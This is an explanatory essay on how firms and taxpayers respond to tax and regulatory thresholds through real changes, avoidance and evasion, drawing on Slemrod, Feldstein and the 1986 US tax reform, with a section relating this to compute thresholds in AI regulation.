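# Real responses, avoidance and evasion: how firms react to tax and regulatory thresholds, and what this implies for AI compute thresholds

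## What separates a real response from avoidance and evasion?

When a tax or regulation applies only above a certain size, some people and firms above that size find a way to get below it. Public-finance economists sort these reactions into three classes. In a real response, the underlying activity changes, for example when someone works less or a company employs fewer people. Avoidance legally lowers the tax bill without changing the activity. Evasion lowers it illegally, usually through a false report. Economists developed this classification for taxes, but it is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because several laws now place duties on the developer of an AI model once its training computation exceeds a fixed amount.

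Suppose a labour law applies to firms with 50 or more employees. A firm with 52 can report 49 in three ways. It can let three people go, which is a real response. It can avoid the law by setting up a second company and moving three of the staff onto that company's books, while everyone stays at the same desks. Or it can evade the law by still employing 52 people and writing 49 on the form. An official who reads only the firm's own filing sees 49 in all three cases, although people lose their jobs only in the first.

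### Two lines, drawn one after the other

*Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration* (Slemrod and Yitzhaki 1999; published in the *Handbook of Public Economics* in 2002) defines evasion as illegal responses to a tax and divides legal responses into real responses and avoidance. In a real response, the taxpayer chooses a different mix of goods and leisure (the "consumption basket") because the tax has changed relative prices. An income tax, for instance, reduces the take-home pay that a person gives up for an hour of free time. Avoidance lowers the tax without changing the basket.

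The second line is needed because legality separates avoidance from evasion but not from real responses. Denis Healey, a former British finance minister, put the difference between avoidance and evasion at "the thickness of a prison wall". But as Slemrod (2015) points out in *Tax Administration and Tax Systems*, working fewer hours, a real response, is just as legal as hiring an accountant to hunt for deductions, which is avoidance. He adds that a person who saves $1,000 through avoidance will probably spend it on something, but this extra spending does not make the avoidance a real response.

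A firm has no consumption basket, so the natural equivalent is its underlying activity: how many people work there, what they make and how much they make. By that test, the job cuts are a real response and setting up the second company is avoidance.

Slemrod and Yitzhaki's examples of avoidance include changing the legal form of a business, renaming a consumer loan as a home equity loan, and retiming, which means moving a transaction into a different tax year. Retiming is the least obvious example because selling a building in December instead of January does change something in the world, but the owner sells the same building either way, and only the date relative to the tax rules differs. British practitioners use the word more narrowly. PCT Online's *Tax Avoidance*, a chapter in the 2026–27 edition of a tax textbook, reserves "avoidance" for arrangements contrary to the intention of parliament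 and classes bringing a sale forward ahead of a rate change as "ordinary" tax planning.

### Where the lines blur

Slemrod and Yitzhaki quote Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes on the legal line between avoidance and evasion, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916). A resident had placed stocks and bonds in trust with a trustee in another state and kept the income for life, and the court upheld an inheritance tax on the whole fund. Holmes wrote that a case falls on one side of the law's line or the other, and that people on the safe side are no worse off legally for having used everything the law permits. He added that an act condemned as evasion is on the wrong side of the line.

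Slemrod and Yitzhaki end the quotation there, but Holmes went on to describe the line as the one "indicated by the policy if not by the mere letter of the law" (quoted in full in Robert H. Jackson's *Equity in the Administration of Federal Taxes*, 1935). The full sentence gives much weaker support to a clean test of legality, because a scheme can satisfy every word of a statute and still defeat its policy. Jackson, then a lawyer at the federal tax bureau, did not believe in an exact line. He described a "twilight zone" between taxable and nontaxable transactions, where honest people could disagree about both the facts and the law.

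Slemrod and Yitzhaki give a rival definition in a footnote, which the economist John Kay offered in 1980. For Kay, evasion means concealing or misrepresenting the nature of a transaction. In avoidance, the taxpayer admits the facts but has arranged them so that the tax treatment differs from what the legislation intended. The two definitions mostly agree on the 52-person firm. Falsely reporting 49 employees is evasion, and setting up an openly declared second company is avoidance.

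Kay's definition and a strict test of legality can lead to different results when someone discloses the facts but gets the law wrong. Suppose the labour law counts companies under common ownership as one employer, and the owner files two separate returns that plainly disclose the common ownership. This is not evasion under Kay's definition, because the owner hid nothing. Under a strict test of legality, the firm has failed in its duty, but whether that is evasion depends on whether evasion also requires bad intent. British tax lawyers say it does. PCT Online limits evasion to dishonest conduct and has a separate class, "honest misdeclaration", for returns that are wrong but not dishonest.

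Sources disagree about how blurred the legal line between avoidance and evasion is. Slemrod and Yitzhaki call it "often blurry" in practice, because the law may be unclear, or clear but unknown to the taxpayer or effectively ignored by the administration. PCT Online denies that avoidance shades into evasion, arguing that dishonesty is a tolerably well-defined concept. I think that answers a narrower question than the one that worries economists. Dishonesty may well distinguish the crime, but a firm can't use it to work out in advance whether its arrangement will succeed, and Tax Policy Associates, a British tax-policy group, notes that avoidance has no single legal definition. Britain's tax authority, by its own count, lost 6 of 37 avoidance cases in 2024/25. A taxpayer who loses such a case need not have lied, only used a scheme that failed to save the tax.

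Some responses are hard to classify as either avoidance or real. Slemrod reports that Chile taxed cars heavily and panel trucks lightly, and that manufacturers came to build a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back. They had designed and built a different vehicle, but only to qualify for the lower tax. In Puerto Rico the two kinds of response depended on each other. For many years income earned there escaped US tax, so American drug companies sold powder at a low price to a subsidiary on the island, which pressed it into pills and sold them back at a high price. Most of the profit therefore appeared in Puerto Rico, although most of the value came from research on the mainland. But the companies needed a working plant on the island to shift the profit, so the avoidance brought some real investment with it.

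Slemrod and Yitzhaki say that fine distinctions among the responses are impossible and, for many issues, not crucial. That view is reasonable for a treasury, which loses the same revenue however a taxpayer lowers their tax bill, but much less reasonable for a safety rule. If a law covers large chemical plants because large plants are dangerous, building a smaller plant reduces the danger, but registering one plant as two does not.

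### Kinks, notches and bunching

How strong an incentive a threshold creates depends on its shape. Suppose each employee adds $4,000 a year to the firm's profit, before counting any costs the law imposes.

A **notch** is a threshold at which the total burden jumps. For example, a firm might make $4,000 a year per employee, before paying $40,000 a year for a law that applies once it has 50 employees. It makes $196,000 with 49 employees but only $168,000 with 52, so it gains $28,000 by dropping to 49. It would need 59 employees to match what it made with 49, and it has no financial reason to stay between 50 and 58.

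At a **kink**, the rate changes only for units past the threshold. Suppose the law instead costs a firm $1,000 for its fiftieth employee and for each one after that. The firm with 52 employees now pays $3,000 and makes $205,000, which is more than the $196,000 it would make with 49, so it keeps all 52. Only a firm whose fiftieth employee would add less than $1,000 has a reason to stop at 49.

Such choices show up in the data as **bunching**, an excess of firms just below the threshold. If the general pattern of firm sizes suggests that about 100 firms should have 49 employees, and the register shows 160, the excess is about 60 firms. Economists use this excess to measure how strongly people respond to a threshold, but it doesn't show what the firms did. Some may have cut jobs, while others may have lied about their headcount. The count can also miss firms altogether, because a firm of 52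 that splits into two companies of 26 drops below the threshold without ever appearing at 49.

A threshold for AI models is normally a notch, since the duties attach to the model as a whole once it crosses the number.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs, and each adjustment takes a great deal of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of these arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. For example, ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second reach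 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. Training compute excludes inference compute, which the model uses to answer questions after training.

A compute threshold attaches duties, such as reporting or safety testing, to models above a chosen figure. Laws most often set that figure at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

Legislators care about what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. But nobody can measure that before the model exists, and tests on a finished model can miss things. Training compute is easier to work with. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies because large training runs cost millions of dollars. Training compute also tracks performance, since a model's prediction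 errors fall fairly smoothly and regularly as compute, data and model size grow together.

The link between compute and practical abilities is looser. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, and scores then jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Later adjustments to a trained model can add abilities using a small fraction of the original compute. Training methods also improve. The article cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model with a sixteenth of the operations. The article therefore recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger" for closer scrutiny and updating it over time. There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Most estimates cover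 only the final run of the main training phase and leave out test runs and later adjustments, while legal definitions can differ in what they include.

Tax law has long relied on substitutes of this sort. Slemrod explains that an income tax should in principle tax the gain on a share as its price rises, but annual gains are hard to measure, so many countries tax the gain only when the owner sells. This is practical, but it also encourages owners to time their sales around the tax. Whenever a rule measures something other than what it is meant to target, people have room to change the measurement without changing the target.

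### Two orderings that are easy to mix up

The classification so far orders responses by legality, from real responses through avoidance to evasion. Slemrod also proposed a ranking by size, based on the US tax reforms of the 1980s. The timing of transactions responds most, followed by financial and accounting changes such as relabelling, and real activity responds least. People often confuse the two rankings, partly because real responses come first in one and last in the other.

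| What the firm does | By legality | By size of response |
|---|---|---|
| Brings a sale forward to December, before a tax rise in January | Avoidance | First (timing) |
| Moves three employees into a second company | Avoidance | Second (relabelling) |
| Cuts three jobs | Real response | Third (real activity) |
| Reports 49 employees when it has 52 | Evasion | No rank of its own |

Merging the lists wrongly suggests that firms will break the law before they change what they do. The ranking does not imply this, because the responses in both of its upper places can be legal. The opposite mistake is to assume that a response "only on paper" must involve cheating. A reporting response is a change in the reported figure without a matching change in activity, and it can be legal or illegal. If a developer's declared total falls from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 0.9 × 10^25 while the training run stays the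 same, the developer may have lied about the number of operations, or it may have left out a stage of training that the law does not require it to count.

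## Where does the ranking come from, and what does it rank?

Slemrod's ranking by size summarises how American taxpayers reacted to two federal income tax reforms in the 1980s. The Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 lowered the top personal income tax rate from 70% to 50% and cut the other rates by about 23% in three annual steps. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered the top rate again, to 28% by 1988, and reduced the main corporate rate from 46% to 34%. Congress made up the lost revenue by removing deductions and exclusions.

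One of those exclusions covered capital gains, the profits people make when they sell shares, land or other assets. Through 1986 the government taxed only 40% of a long-term gain, so a person in the 50% bracket paid 20%. From January 1987 it taxed the whole gain, at up to 28%. The same law cut the tax on high salaries and raised the tax on capital gains, and investors knew about the increase before it took effect.

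Slemrod argued in *Do Taxes Matter?* (1992) that lower tax rates had increased work, saving and investment far less than supporters of "supply-side" economics had predicted. He also pointed out that, besides making work or saving less attractive, a tax gives people reasons to misreport income, change the date of a transaction or adopt a different legal form. The ranking developed over a 1990 book on the 1986 Act, the 1992 paper and a 1995 article that sorted the responses into three tiers.

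In *Tax Systems*, a summary of his research, Slemrod (2002) described "a clear hierarchy of behavioral responses", with "the effect of taxes on the timing of transactions" at the top. He called the response of labour supply, saving and investment "much smaller" than retiming, income shifting and other financial or "renaming" changes. Shifting and renaming therefore fall in the middle. Wojciech Kopczuk, a former student of Slemrod's, gives the same order of size in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity* (2025), but he starts with the smallest response, so retiming comes third.

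Evasion has no fixed place in the ranking. Slemrod discusses it under a separate heading and notes that most studies of tax responses rely on figures that taxpayers report to the authorities. An estimate from those figures may combine a real change with false reporting, and the economist can't tell how much of each it contains.

### Timing

Americans realised 96.3% more capital gains in 1986 than in 1985 (Slemrod 1996, *High-Income Families and the Tax Changes of the 1980s*). Investors realise a gain when they sell the asset. An investor in the top bracket with a $100,000 gain owed $20,000 if they sold in December 1986 and $28,000 if they sold a month later.

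Feldstein (1995) reported in *Behavioral Responses to Tax Rates* that realised gains then fell sharply. The fall has two possible causes. One is temporary: some investors had already made the sales they would otherwise have made in 1987 or 1988. The other is permanent: some may have decided never to sell their assets because selling now cost more. Early studies could not separate the two effects because they compared different taxpayers in a single year. Slemrod reports that later researchers, who followed the same taxpayers over several years, found that the temporary effect was much larger.

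In Slemrod's own regressions, the lasting effect of a higher capital gains tax rate was larger than the temporary one. He used annual data from 1954 to 1990 to study the share of all capital gains that went to the top 0.5% of households. He estimated that raising the top gains rate by 8 percentage points, the size of the 1986 change, would permanently lower that share by 9 or 10 points. If people expected the increase, the share would first rise by 6 points in the year before it. These estimates don't strictly contradict the other studies, because one group's share of gains can move differently from the total, but they suggest that retiming was not the only effect of the higher rate.

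Stock options are a cleaner case. An option lets an executive buy the employer's shares at a fixed price, and the profit is generally taxed as pay in the year the executive uses the option, so the executive can choose the tax year. In *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?* (2000), Austan Goolsbee followed several thousand corporate executives from 1991 to 1995, which included the 1993 increase in the top tax rate.

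Goolsbee expressed the result as an elasticity of taxable income, which is the percentage change in reported taxable income when the share of an extra dollar kept after tax rises by 1%. The elasticity was above 1 in the short run, but after a year it was at most 0.4 and probably closer to zero. Most of the change in income came from the highest-paid executives, who exercised their stock options before the higher rates took effect. Salaries and bonuses hardly changed.

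Employees can also shift ordinary pay from one year to the next if their employer cooperates. *Tax Reforms and Intertemporal Shifting of Wage Income* (2016), by Kreiner, Leth-Petersen and Skov, uses monthly payroll records to study Denmark's cut in its top tax rate on wages from January 2010. Some high earners received less pay in the last months of 2009 and more in January. In annual figures, this would look as if the lower tax had led people to earn more. Once the researchers allowed for the postponed pay, little of the apparent response remained.

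Slemrod lists further examples, including the timing of foreign investments, marriages and births. He also reports a small effect on the timing of deaths around changes in the US estate tax, but adds that families may have changed only the reported date. If so, this is evasion, although it would appear in the statistics as a timing response.

### Moving income to another tax

The 1986 Act also set the top personal tax rate below the corporate rate, at 28% against 34%, for the first time since the federal income tax began. An ordinary American company, known as a C-corporation, pays corporate income tax on its profits, and its owners pay personal tax when it distributes them. An S-corporation generally pays no corporate income tax, and its owners report the profits on their personal returns. Many owners could therefore lower their tax by filing for S status, without changing what the business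 did.

Slemrod reports that companies made 375,000 filings for S status in the first six months of 1987, compared with about 150,000 in a typical half-year between 1983 and 1986. S-corporations filed 22% of all corporate tax returns in 1985 and 42% in 1990. Their combined net income rose from $8.3 billion in 1986 to $32.3 billion in 1990. The number of C-corporation returns, which had grown for two decades, fell by more than 450,000 between 1986 and 1990.

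The companies that switched were mostly small, since S-corporations still held only slightly more than 4% of corporate assets after the surge. Companies also had reasons to switch besides lower personal rates. Congress had abolished a rule that let C-corporations avoid one layer of tax when they sold assets, and had tightened their minimum tax.

This shift helps explain a second change, the jump in the incomes that rich Americans reported. Between 1984 and 1990, the reported income of the top 0.5% of taxpayers rose by $137.5 billion in 1990 dollars, of which S-corporations supplied $27.2 billion and partnerships $21.3 billion. Many wealthy people had used partnerships to generate losses that they could deduct from their other income, and the 1986 Act restricted those deductions. Some of the rise in partnership income therefore came from losses that no longer appeared on tax returns.

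Part of the jump came from a change in the official measure of income, not from any change in what taxpayers did. The statistics used adjusted gross income, which included only 40% of long-term capital gains before 1987 and all of them afterwards. Under the definition in force each year, the top 0.5% received 7.4% of adjusted gross income in 1984 and 10.8% in 1990, a rise of 3.4 points. Slemrod found a rise of 2.7 points when he applied the 1984 definition to both years, and only 1.9 points with the 1990 definition.

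Wages are harder to fit into this account. They made up $57 billion of the $137.5 billion, more than any other source. Slemrod suggests that some of this was relabelling too. Lower personal rates made cash pay more attractive relative to untaxed fringe benefits, and gave owners who had left profits inside a company a reason to pay themselves higher salaries. He called the evidence for this speculative and said he had not fully explained the rise in wages at the top. In later work with Roger Gordon, he found patterns in company profits and personal pay that suggested people were shifting income between the corporate and personal taxes.

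Gerald Auten and Robert Carroll, then at the US Treasury, followed the same taxpayers from 1985 to 1989. This avoids the problem that the richest households in one year may be different kinds of people from the richest in another. Slemrod points out that people over 65 headed far fewer of the richest households in 1990 than in 1984, so comparing the top group in those two years partly compares retired investors with working executives. Among people who had faced the highest tax rates in 1985, Auten and Carroll found that real wages rose by only 4.9%, while income from S-corporations rose by 161.8% and income from partnerships by 351.4%. The wage figure is probably somewhat too low, because people chosen for an unusually good year tend to have a more ordinary one later.

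### Work, saving and investment

The evidence on real activity is mainly that economists looked for changes and did not find them. Slemrod drew on separate studies of the hours that affluent people worked and of household saving, and concluded that none of the main real variables responded markedly to the two reforms. This agrees with a much larger body of research on working hours. Saez, Slemrod and Giertz report in their survey, *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* (2009, published in a journal in 2012), that most economists put the elasticity of labour supply close to zero for men of prime working age. This means that these men barely change their hours when their take-home wage changes. Married women are the main exception, because taxes significantly affect whether they take paid work.

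A small measured response to a tax may mean that people don't want to work or save differently, or that they had an easier way to lower the tax. Slemrod asks why someone who can easily avoid the estate tax would bother to save less as well.

*How Do Firms Respond to Corporate Taxes?* measures both kinds of response by their effect on reported taxable income. It uses the tax filings of private American firms to estimate that when the expected tax rate on an extra dollar of profit rises by 10%, reported taxable income falls by 9.1%. Changes in the scale of the business account for 3.0 percentage points of this fall, and the other 6.1 come from accounting changes, such as moving revenue and expenses between years. The real response is again the smaller one, as the ranking predicts, but it is still a third of the total.

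### The dispute over taxable income

Martin Feldstein, who had supervised Slemrod's doctorate, studied the same reform and argued instead that taxable income was highly sensitive to tax rates. If so, cutting the rates would cost the government much less than official forecasts assumed, because people would report more income. It would also greatly reduce the deadweight loss, the harm that a tax does to taxpayers beyond the money it raises.

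Feldstein argued that it didn't matter whether the extra income came from longer hours or from less avoidance. Kopczuk explains why. At a tax rate of 50%, a person will pay an accountant up to 50 cents to remove a dollar from taxable income. The same person will also cut back on work until the free time gained by giving up the last dollar of earnings is worth only about 50 cents. Either way, removing the last dollar from the tax return wastes about 50 cents. An economist therefore needs to know only how much taxable income changes, which tax returns show directly.

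Saez and colleagues put this into a formula. If the government raises the top tax rate slightly, the fraction of the expected extra revenue that it loses through taxpayers' reactions is

τ / (1 − τ) × e × a

where τ is the current tax rate, e is the elasticity of taxable income, and a describes how thinly incomes are spread at the top (about 1.6 in the United States). With a tax rate of 35% and an elasticity of 0.5, the government loses 43% of the expected gain. The same reasoning gives the rate that raises the most revenue, 1 / (1 + a × e). That rate is 76% if the elasticity is 0.2, 56% if it is 0.5 and 38% if it is 1. An argument about elasticities is therefore also an argument about how heavily a government can usefully tax the rich.

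The formula goes wrong when income moves from one tax to another. Suppose the owner of a C-corporation with $1 million of profit switches to S status after the reform. Personal taxable income rises by $1 million, which looks like a strong response to lower personal rates. But the government collects up to $280,000 in personal tax and gives up about $340,000 in corporate tax, and the business produces nothing more. Moving income between years causes a similar error, since a dollar shifted into January is missing from December. Kopczuk quotes Slemrod's remedy of adding personal and corporate income together and valuing them over several years. Kopczuk thinks researchers have still not dealt with this problem adequately, more than 25 years later.

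Feldstein's result also depended on very few taxpayers. He followed married couples from 1985 to 1988 and found that taxable income, excluding capital gains and adjusted for general income growth, rose by 71.6% in the group that had paid the highest rates. Slemrod pointed out that this group contained only 57 couples. Partnerships and S-corporations supplied nearly three-quarters of the group's increase, and almost half of that came from one taxpayer, whose S-corporation income rose from about $5,000 to more than $3 million. Feldstein had tried to remove companies that changed their legal form by excluding anyone who had S-corporation income in 1988 but none in 1985. This taxpayer stayed in the sample because of the $5,000.

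With better data, on 4,387 taxpayers in the same brackets, Auten and Carroll still concluded that tax rates appeared to be an important cause of the growth in high incomes, although the result depended somewhat on which taxpayers they included and how they weighted them. They also warned that total tax revenue might not rise in proportion to personal income, because some of that income might have come from elsewhere in the tax system.

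A competing explanation, unrelated to tax, was that incomes in the United States had been growing more unequal since about 1970, perhaps because new technology rewarded educated workers. Slemrod tried to separate this trend from the effect of tax rates, using the gap between high and low wages in the general population to measure it. In the data up to 1985, the trend explained about twice as much of the rise in top wages as tax rates did. When he added the years to 1990, tax rates appeared to explain almost all of the rise.

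Don Fullerton, who commented on the paper at the conference where Slemrod presented it, doubted that people had suddenly become more sensitive to tax rates. Rates had been falling for decades, but in 1986 Congress also changed the structure of the tax, including the rules on losses and which of the personal and corporate rates was higher. Fullerton concluded that responses to rates "pale in comparison" with responses to structure, and Slemrod adopted much of this argument in the published version. If Fullerton is right, the large amount of shifting in the ranking reflects an unusual opportunity that Congress created in 1986, rather than how people generally react to changes in tax rates.

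Later estimates of the elasticity were lower. Slemrod attributes this partly to the tax increases of 1990 and 1993, and partly to the mid-1990s, when inequality rose sharply again without any change in the tax structure that could explain it. In their later survey, Saez and colleagues placed an elasticity of 0.5 in the middle to upper part of the published range. Slemrod's reading of what happened after 1986 has held up better than Feldstein's. But this doesn't show that real activity is insensitive to tax, since estimates can fall when researchers remove the shifting, even if a real response remains.

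### Evidence that real activity does move

Nada Eissa used the 1986 reform to test whether married women worked more when their tax rates fell. Women with high-earning husbands received the largest cuts, because the tax system added their pay to their husbands' and had therefore taxed it at the highest rates. Eissa found that after the reform these women increased their work relative to other married women. Slemrod accepted the finding but did not think it generalised, because married women earned only a small part of the labour income of the top 1%, and earlier research had already found that their working hours were more sensitive than anyone else's. Feldstein thought the effect was large enough to justify taxing married women at lower marginal rates than their husbands.

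Karel Mertens offers a broader challenge in a research brief for the Cato Institute. The brief describes a study of tax changes and incomes from 1946 to 2012, which he later published with José Luis Montiel Olea. Governments often change taxes in response to the economy, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Mertens therefore used historical accounts of each tax law to pick out changes made for other reasons. He kept only those that took effect within a year of becoming law, to limit the time people had to react in advance.

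He found a short-run elasticity of taxable income of about 1.2 for all taxpayers and 1.5 for the top 1%. Lower rates were also followed by higher national output and lower unemployment, which changes in paperwork alone could not produce. He roughly calculated that the elasticity of total hours worked was about 0.8, which would make extra hours about two-thirds of the 1.2 response for all taxpayers. The ranking would then be wrong, at least for the population as a whole.

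There are reasons not to go that far. The Cato Institute brief acknowledges that only a limited number of tax reforms suit the method, and that it may not have removed every influence of the economy on tax policy. By leaving out changes people could foresee long in advance, Mertens also left out some of the best opportunities for retiming. But the 1986 rise in capital gains tax took effect within months and still doubled realised gains, so his method would not exclude all retiming. His results still make it hard to claim that real activity never responds much to tax.

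### "First" and "largest" are different claims

Slemrod's wording does not imply that a taxpayer tries retiming first and moves on to relabelling or real changes only if that fails. The ranking is easy to read as a sequence because retiming is often both large and early. In 1986, for example, investors sold assets before the higher tax started. But much of this response reversed within a year or two, as did most of what Goolsbee measured among executives. Whether retiming counts as the largest response therefore depends partly on how long the economist measures it.

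Conversions to S status took longer and did not reverse in the same way. S corporations' share of corporate returns was still high four years after the reform. Real changes may take longer still. Feldstein compared 1985 with 1988, and Auten and Carroll compared 1985 with 1989. Neither comparison could detect someone who chose a different career because of the tax, or a company that built a factory ten years later. Mertens calls the long-run effects extremely difficult to measure with American data alone. The small real response of the late 1980s is therefore good evidence about the first few years after a reform but weak evidence about later decades.

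The ranking can also depend on whether responses are measured in percentages or dollars, because a large percentage of a small total can be worth less than a small percentage of a large one. A 96.3% rise in realised gains and a near-zero change in working hours are percentages of very different amounts. For the rich Americans whom Slemrod studied, the order is the same in dollars. In 1984 the top 0.5% had $35.7 billion of capital gains and $101.6 billion of wages and salaries, so doubling their gains would have added as much income as a 35% pay rise. A typical employee has few gains to realise and cannot choose when the employer pays. Even among Goolsbee's executives, those without stock options showed little response to the tax increase.

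The size of each response also depends on the rules. Slemrod describes the elasticity of taxable income as partly determined by policy, rather than fixed by people's preferences. If Congress had made it harder for companies to switch to S status in 1986, fewer would have switched. Congress could also have applied the higher capital gains rate from the day it announced the change, leaving investors no time to sell at the lower rate.

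## Why would reporting move before real activity, and when would it not?

Reporting usually moves more than real activity because changing a report costs less than changing the activity it describes. But a false report can bring a penalty, and a legal rearrangement needs lawyers and accountants, so a firm just above a threshold may find it cheaper to shrink a little.

### Evasion as a gamble

In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo adapted Gary Becker's economic theory of crime to tax returns. In their model, which Slemrod and Yitzhaki set out in their survey, a taxpayer has a fixed income and decides only how much of it to report. The tax authority discovers hidden income with probability p. If it does, it collects the missing tax plus a penalty of θ for every dollar hidden.

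With a tax rate of t, hiding a dollar saves t with probability 1 − p and costs θ with probability p. The taxpayer gains on average if

(1 − p)t > pθ

Suppose the tax rate is 30%, the chance of detection is 10% and the penalty is 50 cents per hidden dollar, on top of the tax owed. Hiding a dollar then saves 27 cents in tax on average and adds 5 cents in expected penalties, for an average gain of 22 cents. Even a cautious person will hide something, because the risk on a small sum is small. More cautious people will stop sooner, since each further dollar hidden increases the loss if they are caught.

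Yitzhaki pointed out in 1974 that many countries base the penalty on the tax evaded rather than the income hidden. The penalty for hiding a dollar is then θt, and the condition becomes (1 − p)t > pθt. The tax rate cancels out because a higher rate raises the gain from evading and the penalty in the same proportion. Its only other effect is to leave the taxpayer poorer. If people take fewer risks when they are poorer, a tax increase should reduce evasion.

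Early evidence suggested the opposite. Charles Clotfelter, the first to study the question with American audit data, found that noncompliance rose strongly with the marginal tax rate, with an elasticity between 0.5 and more than 3. But people with higher tax rates also have higher incomes, so it is hard to separate the effect of the tax rate from the effect of income.

Yitzhaki's correction also applies to regulation. A more burdensome rule makes evasion more attractive if the fine is a fixed sum, but not if the fine rises in proportion to the compliance cost that the firm has saved.

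The larger problem is that the model predicts far too much evasion. Slemrod and Yitzhaki put the US audit rate at about 1.5% of returns and the ordinary civil penalty at about 20% of the tax evaded, so evading a dollar of tax gains 98 cents on average. Someone who cared only about the average outcome would hide all their income unless the chance of detection exceeded 83%. Yet the US tax authority estimated that only about 17% of income tax went unpaid. Most people are more cautious than the person in this example, but the caution they show in other decisions is too small to explain the difference. Slemrod and Yitzhaki therefore think the puzzle is why people pay.

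The audit rate understates the chance of detection. Employers report wages to the tax authority, whose computers compare them with the employee's return, so an employee who hides wages runs a high risk of being caught even without an audit.

The chance of detection may also rise with the amount hidden. Suppose it rises by one percentage point for every $1,000, and the penalty is 20% of the evaded tax. A person who cares only about the average outcome would then hide about $41,700, because beyond that point the added risk to everything already hidden outweighs the gain from hiding more. If the chance of detection were constant, the same person would hide either everything or nothing.

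Some wrong returns are not gambles. In intensive audits of 1988 returns, 60% of middle-income taxpayers had understated their tax, 26% had reported it correctly and 14% had overstated it. Some of the errors in both directions were probably honest mistakes, and others may reflect doubt about what the law requires. Suzanne Scotchmer and Slemrod modelled a taxpayer who doesn't know whether an auditor would settle on a high or a low figure. A wider gap makes the worst outcome worse, so the taxpayer reports more. But Beck and Jung showed that the result can reverse when the auditor might settle on any figure within a range. The theory therefore gives no firm prediction about a quantity such as training compute, which has no agreed method of counting.

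### What avoidance costs, and why it can change real choices

Allingham and Sandmo hold real income fixed, so their model can't show whether a tax makes people work less or only report less. *A General Model of the Behavioral Response to Taxation* (Slemrod 1998) allows both to change. A person earns true income wL, the wage w times hours worked L, and keeps an amount A of it off the tax return. Doing so has a cost, C(wL, A), which includes professional fees and the taxpayer's own effort.

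In the simplest case, the cost of avoidance depends only on A, the amount of income removed from the return. The person keeps removing income until removing one more dollar costs as much as the tax it saves, so the marginal cost of avoidance equals the tax rate.

Suppose a person faces a 40% tax rate, and the cost of removing another dollar from their taxable income on paper starts at zero and rises by one cent for every $1,000 already removed. They remove $40,000, at which point removing another dollar would cost as much as the tax it saves. They can also lower their taxable income by working less. Giving up the first hour is a small loss, because they barely preferred the pay to the free time, but the loss grows with each further hour. If the loss per dollar of earnings given up starts at zero and rises by five cents for every $1,000, they give up $8,000 of earnings. The paper response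 is five times as large as the real one, which matches Slemrod's ranking by size, but neither comes first, because both start as soon as there is a tax. Both also halve if the rate falls to 20%.

In this simple case, easy avoidance does not reduce the tax's effect on real activity. Apart from any effect of being poorer, the person would give up the same $8,000 of earnings if avoidance were impossible, because the tax takes 40 cents of the next dollar they earn either way. Slemrod asks why anyone who can easily avoid the estate tax would bother to save less. The reasoning behind his question therefore holds only if the amount a person really earns or saves affects what avoidance costs.

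Slemrod argues that earning more generally makes a given amount of avoidance cheaper, because a large deduction for work expenses looks more plausible on a return that shows a large income. He calls this the avoidance-facilitating effect. If one more dollar of earnings cuts the cost of defending existing deductions by five cents, a person with a 40% tax rate gains 65 cents from that dollar instead of 60, so the tax discourages work less than a 40% rate otherwise would.

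In the extreme case, the cost of avoidance depends only on reported income. Suppose the tax authority questions anyone who reports less than $50,000 and ignores everyone else. A person who earns $60,000 and one who earns $90,000 can both report $50,000 at the same cost, and neither pays tax on the next dollar they earn. The tax makes them poorer but gives them no reason to work less, however strongly they would otherwise react. Similarly, a firm that could report 49 employees as cheaply with 520 staff as with 52 would have no reason to cut jobs.

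A small real response is therefore hard to interpret. Slemrod concludes that statistical analysis generally cannot separate people's preferences from the effect of easy avoidance unless the researcher can observe something that makes avoidance easier or harder. Studies of how people respond to wages don't solve the problem, because a pay cut and a tax rise may reduce take-home pay by the same amount, but only the tax rise gives people a reason to look for ways to avoid tax.

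### Legal shelters can expose evasion

So far, each way of lowering a tax bill has had its own separate cost. *Tax Sheltering and the Cost of Evasion* (Cowell, 1990) models taxpayers who can use a legal shelter, evade, or do both. A shelter has a fixed cost plus a constant charge for every dollar sheltered. Suppose the fixed cost is $6,000, the charge is 10 cents per dollar, and the tax rate is 40%. Each sheltered dollar then saves 30 cents after the charge, so the shelter pays only for someone with more than $20,000 of income. An honest taxpayer above that level shelters all their income.

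But the tax authority can work out that nobody with less than $20,000 would have bought the shelter, so a customer who reports $12,000 draws attention. Cowell argued, as Slemrod and Yitzhaki explain, that some people who use shelters would also evade if sheltering did not draw this attention. In some cases, taxpayers may divide completely into avoiders and evaders.

Avoidance and evasion can also encourage each other. Slemrod and Yitzhaki describe a model by Cross and Shaw in which people must spend money to learn about both methods, so someone who investigates an illegal scheme may come across a barely legal one at little extra cost. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the authority can see. A firm that openly registers a second company leaves a public record, and a labour inspector who notices it may start counting the staff, whereas changing the date of a sale attracts less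 notice.

### How firms sort themselves at a notch

A firm facing a notch gets no benefit until it is below the threshold, whereas a person can lower an income tax bill a little at a time. *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance* (Kanbur and Keen, 2014) contains the closest published model of how firms respond to a notch. The tax in the model, like value added tax, applies to all of a firm's sales once they exceed a threshold. Firms differ in how much they could sell, and those that could exceed the threshold have four options, described here using terms from a shorter article, *Reducing Informality* (Kanbur and Keen, 2015). "Adjusters" really sell less and stay just below the threshold. "Ghosts" sell as much as they can but report a figure below the threshold, or don't report at all. "Cheats" register for the tax but declare only part of their sales. The remaining firms declare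 everything and pay in full.

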